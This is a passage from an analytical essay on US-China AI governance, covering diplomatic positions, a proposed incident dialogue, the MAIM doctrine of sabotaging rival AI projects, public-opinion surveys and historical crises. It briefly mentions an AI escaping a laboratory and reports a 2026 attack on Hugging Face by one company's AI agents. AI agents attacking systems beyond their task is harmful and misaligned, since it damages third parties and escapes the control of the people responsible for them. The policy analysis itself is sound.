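China wants a say in the rules, a stable relationship with the United States and an end to the chip controls. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reported that when a journalist asked whether direct talks with Washington meant a change of policy, a ministry spokesman answered that the UN should remain the main channel. A country that is behind gains from rules that slow the leader, so Beijing gives up little by calling for them. Its concern about safety can still be sincere, because an AI that escaped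 from a laboratory in California could do great damage in China.

Some specialists on both sides favour starting small. Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent forum modelled partly on the talks about safety at sea that the two countries' armed forces have held since 1998. They conclude that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

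Political disputes have interrupted even the talks about safety at sea. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel would be more useful if both governments promised in advance to keep it open during disputes over other issues.

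### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

States that don't trust each other might still hold back if each could stop the other from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state on the verge of dominating the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so the rivals would disable its project first. Knowing this, no state would try. The threats form a ladder:

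1. Spy on the rival's AI projects.
2. Secretly spoil its training runs, using hackers or insiders.
3. Openly attack its data centres or power stations with cyberweapons.
4. Bomb the data centres.

For the threat of attack to work, each state must be able to detect a rival's bid for dominance early enough to stop it, and have weapons capable of doing so. Both states must know which projects would provoke an attack. The attacker must also expect the victim to accept the loss of a data centre without starting a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments explain to each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

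Critics doubt that these conditions hold. Under MAIM, states threaten to respond to progress in research, which is gradual and mostly invisible, whereas everyone would notice the attack that triggers a nuclear response. A project could also spread its work across several data centres. If a country had ten suitable centres and an attacker had an 80 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all ten would be about 11 per cent. Governments that feared sabotage would have a reason to put data centres underground, which would also make them harder to inspect. A rival with only a few weeks to act might attack on poor evidence.

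MAIM also deters only bids for dominance. Two countries advancing at the same reckless speed would have no reason to sabotage each other, even though either might lose control of its AI. MAIM would not oblige anyone to share the benefits of AI, either.

Still, the threat of sabotage could help an agreement. A country that expects to lose its data centres if it races alone has less reason to do so, which could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each country does best by cooperating if the others do. The use of force in Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty follows similar reasoning, but the treaty would add inspections so that governments could act on evidence rather than suspicion.

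### Public opinion on international rules

Leaders may find it easier to sign a treaty if voters approve, but campaigners' figures are a poor guide to voters' views. Guerreschi, for example, reports that 77 per cent of American voters support a strong international AI treaty, but doesn't name the pollster or give the wording of the question.

Three surveys from 2025 are more useful. The University of Melbourne ran one with the accounting firm KPMG, and the pollsters Gallup and Pew Research Center each ran one. The questions below are paraphrases.

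| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | Who should regulate AI? (more than one answer allowed) | 76% wanted international laws, 69% national regulation |
| Gallup | 3,128 American adults | With whom should the United States develop AI? | 42% a broad group of allies, 19% only its closest allies, 14% nobody |
| Gallup | The same adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
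| Pew | Adults in 25 countries | Do you trust each of these powers to regulate AI effectively? | Medians of 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States, 27% for China |

People in many countries evidently like the idea of international rules, but they have much less trust in the two countries that would have to write them. None of these questions covered an agreement with China or drawbacks such as foreign inspectors in American data centres. Support would probably have been lower if they had. The surveys also predate the attacks by AI agents in 2026, which may have increased support.

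Public opinion matters less in China, where voters can't remove the government. An American president can also ignore a popular policy if few people base their vote on it.

### Events that have moved governments

Governments have often acted after a frightening event, though not always by cooperating. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. After the crisis, both leaders were willing to sign a treaty, but only one they could already verify from a distance. A comparable agreement today might limit the very largest training runs.

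Even an enormous disaster can lead to a weak agreement. COVID-19 killed many millions of people, yet the members of the World Health Organization took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left the hardest part, on sharing viruses and vaccines, for later. By then the United States had withdrawn from the talks. Governments had spent much of the pandemic blaming each other for it, and they could do the same after a serious AI accident.

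Governments tend to race when a rival succeeds. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the United States responded by creating NASA and spending far more on missiles and science. A sudden Chinese breakthrough in AI would probably prompt a similar American response, even if the new model were dangerous to China as well.

The event most likely to bring the United States and China together is a near miss that frightens both and that neither can blame entirely on the other. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 came close to this. The incident channel followed two months later, although Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk. But the agents belonged to one American company and attacked another. If such agents had cut the power to hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have had to decide within hours whether it was an accident or an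 act of war.
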